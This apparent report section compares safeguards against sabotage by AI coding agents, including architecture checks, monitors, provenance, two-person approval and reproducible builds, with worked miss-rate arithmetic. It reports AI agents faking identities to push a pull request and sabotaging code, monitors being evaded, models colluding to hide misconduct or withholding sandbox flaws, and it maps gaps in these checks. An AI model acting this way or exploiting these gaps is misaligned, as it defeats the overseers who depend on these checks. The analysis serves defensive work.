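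Supply-chain measures protect the route from source code to finished program. A provenance record shows where a file came from. In SLSA, a widely used framework that Enyedi (2026) describes in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, the record identifies the system that built the file, the build instructions and settings, and the exact dependencies. A digital signature lets a user confirm that nobody has altered the file or the record since signing.

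Neither a valid signature nor an accurate provenance record shows that the code is harmless. The malicious SolarWinds updates had valid signatures because the attackers had changed the program before the company signed it. If an untrusted agent's sabotage passed review, an accurate provenance record would trace it to an approved change, which would help an investigator but wouldn't stop the release.

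Two-person approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive step alone. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources. A software team can apply the same rule to merges, releases and changes to the architecture rules. The safeguard depends on two people judging independently. Two accounts aren't enough, since AISI's agent created several false identities to press for its pull request. Each approval also takes a second person's time and may delay the work.

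A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce a byte-for-byte identical file. Two parties can then build the program separately and compare the results. In the SolarWinds case, a clean second build system would have produced a different file from the compromised one. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, while a build from the public repository would have lacked the instruction that activated it.

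Reproducible builds do not protect against sabotage in the reviewed source, because both builders would reproduce it. They also require the team to use fixed versions of its tools and remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps in files.

The table compares these safeguards with a static architecture check. The entries for what each must trust assume the team has set it up sensibly.

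| Safeguard | What it examines | When it acts | What it must trust | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static architecture check | Dependencies in source or compiled code | Before a merge | Tool, rules, file map, baseline, gate | Wrong results, misuse of permitted dependencies, and dependencies the tool can't find | Writing rules and deciding exceptions |
| Sandbox and network restrictions | File, program and network operations | As each operation is attempted | Isolation software and its settings | Harmful code in permitted files, data sent to permitted addresses | Configuration and blocked legitimate work |
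| Human review | The change and its apparent purpose | Usually before a merge | Reviewer's skill, attention and honesty | Subtle faults, and anything outside the submitted change | Skilled people's time |
| AI monitoring | Actions, reasoning or proposed code | During the work or afterwards | Monitor, records and sometimes the agent's reasoning | Behaviour the monitor misjudges or that the records omit | Computing and investigation |
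| Provenance records | Origin of a file and how it was built | At build and release | Build system, signing keys and the verifier | Harm in approved source or a compromised builder | Setting up and verifying records |
| Two-person approval | A request for access, a merge or a release | Before the sensitive step | Two people's identity and independent judgement | Whatever both people overlook | Delay and a second person's time |
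| Reproducible builds | Whether separate builds match | After a build, ideally before release | At least one clean builder, and the source | Harm already in the shared source or tools | Removing variation from the build |

### What published risk reports count

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer relied on architecture checks to limit sabotage, a safety case or a risk report would be the natural place to mention them.

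Anthropic's reports don't list static architecture checks among their safeguards. Its pilot sabotage risk report (Anthropic, 2025) and a risk report from February 2026 both include pull-request monitoring. For measures that can block an action, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has headings for the security of model weights, sandboxing, pull-request reviews and blocking classifiers, but none for architecture checks. These reports come from a single company, and other developers may use different safeguards.

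The closest equivalent to a static architecture check is what the April update calls invariant testing. If two computers in Anthropic's infrastructure are not supposed to exchange network traffic, an automated test checks that they can't. This resembles a rule against a dependency between two modules, but it tests the infrastructure rather than the source code. Anthropic says such tests make both mistakes and malice easier to notice.

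Anthropic's engineers may use architecture checks for ordinary maintenance without regarding them as protection against a hostile model, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic considered the checks and rejected them. Some of the listed safeguards also lack strong evidence. Anthropic had not evaluated its sandboxes and blocking classifiers for internal agents against the sabotage routes in the April update, and thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of them.

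### Whether safeguards add up

Before July, Anthropic had largely relied on "a single layer of defense" in its evaluations, namely the configuration of the test environment. Using several layers is the obvious remedy. Suppose a harmful change has to pass n safeguards, any of which can stop it, and that safeguard i misses a fraction mᵢ of such changes. If the misses are independent, the fraction that gets past all of them is

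m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three safeguards that each miss 10% would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent. This is the usual reason for combining imperfect safeguards.

For two safeguards whose misses have correlation ρ, the fraction that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of harmful changes get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If the safeguards always miss the same changes, 10% get past both, because the second catches nothing that the first missed.

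Two safeguards' misses become correlated when some kinds of harm are hard for both to catch. In an invented example, half of the harmful changes break a dependency rule and half don't. A static check misses 20% of the changes that break a rule and all of those that don't. The team can pair the check with either of two reviewers, who each miss 30% of harmful changes overall. Within each half, the check's misses are independent of the reviewer's.

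| Harmful change | Check misses | Reviewer A misses | Check and A both miss | Reviewer B misses | Check and B both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a dependency rule | 20% | 10% | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Breaks no rule | 100% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 26% | 30% | 10% |

Multiplying the average miss rates, 60% and 30%, predicts that 18% of harmful changes will get through. The actual rate is 26% with Reviewer A, who is good at noticing the structural problems that the check already catches, and 10% with Reviewer B, who is good at noticing wrong results. The difference is even larger when an author always chooses the kind of change most likely to succeed. That author gets through half the time with Reviewer A but only 10% of the time with Reviewer B. A team that already has a dependency check should therefore choose a second safeguard for what it finds among changes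 that pass the check, which the overall detection rate predicts poorly.

Similar safeguards are likely to have similar gaps. Anthropic tested two versions of its monitor, both based on Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside tester's best strategy got past both almost every time. When one Claude model monitors another, the two might also cooperate to hide misconduct. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. This is reassuring about ordinary use but is weaker evidence about a model that is trying to avoid notice.

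Several safeguards can also depend on the agent itself. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and it acknowledges that this works only if the model doesn't consistently withhold what it finds. An architecture check would have a similar problem if the agent wrote the check's rules. Safeguards can also depend on a single administrator's account. If that account can change the gate, waive the review and publish a release, an attacker who obtains it may defeat all three safeguards at once.

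If a person reads only the changes that a tool has flagged, they can't catch anything the tool missed. Suppose the tool detects 80% of harmful changes, the person recognises 70% of those they read, and their misses are independent. If the person reads every change, the two together catch 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 94%. If the person reads only flagged changes, the two catch 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which is less than the 70% the person would catch alone by reading everything. Teams may still have the person read only flagged changes because nobody has time to read them all, but they shouldn't count this as two layers of protection.

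Some harms bypass most of the safeguards. An agent that sends out data during its working session might have to get past a sandbox and a monitor, but the merge gate and the reproducible build would have nothing to examine. Multiplying all four miss rates would therefore greatly overstate the protection.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If four independent safeguards each flag 2% of harmless changes, about 7.8% of harmless changes (1 − 0.98⁴) will be flagged by at least one. For the invented company with 9,995 harmless changes a month, that is about 776 false alarms, compared with about 200 from a single safeguard. Reviewers would then have less time for each alarm, which could raise their miss rate.

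### Fixed rules and the purpose of code

Supporters value static checks because they are deterministic, take little compute and don't depend on the model's honesty. The same code and rules give the same result every time, and an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one. InfoQ reports a similar argument for isolation at Anthropic, where controls on the environment set the hard boundary because the model is probabilistic.

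Fixed rules also depend less on secrecy. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring relies significantly on models not knowing the monitoring's weaknesses, so it would work less well against a model poisoned with that knowledge. A sound rule that only Gateway may import the network library still works if the agent has read it. But the commonly used tools are not sound, and their determinism is then a disadvantage because they miss the same kinds of dependency every time.

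The opposing view is that these checks examine structure and not purpose, so a permitted call passes whether it collects a payment or leaks a customer's record. Verma (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that detection of a loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. A team with strict module boundaries might know exactly which code can reach the network and still not know that an agent is misusing that access.

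How static checks compare with the other safeguards depends on the harm. A good rule on network access makes it easier to review code for exfiltration through the finished program. The checks also use few resources and give consistent results, but these advantages don't help against sabotage that adds no dependency. A monitor or reviewer may do better there because both can consider what the change was supposed to achieve.

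A passed check can give reviewers false confidence and make them less careful. Suppose the check catches 40% of harmful changes and a reviewer independently catches 70%. Together they catch 1 − (0.6 × 0.3), or 82%. If the reviewer relaxes because the check passed and catches only 50%, the total falls to 1 − (0.6 × 0.5), or 70%. That is no better than the careful reviewer alone, and any further loss of attention would make it worse. An easy precaution is to have the gate report "no new prohibited dependencies found" instead of "security check passed," so that the reviewer knows how much is left to examine.
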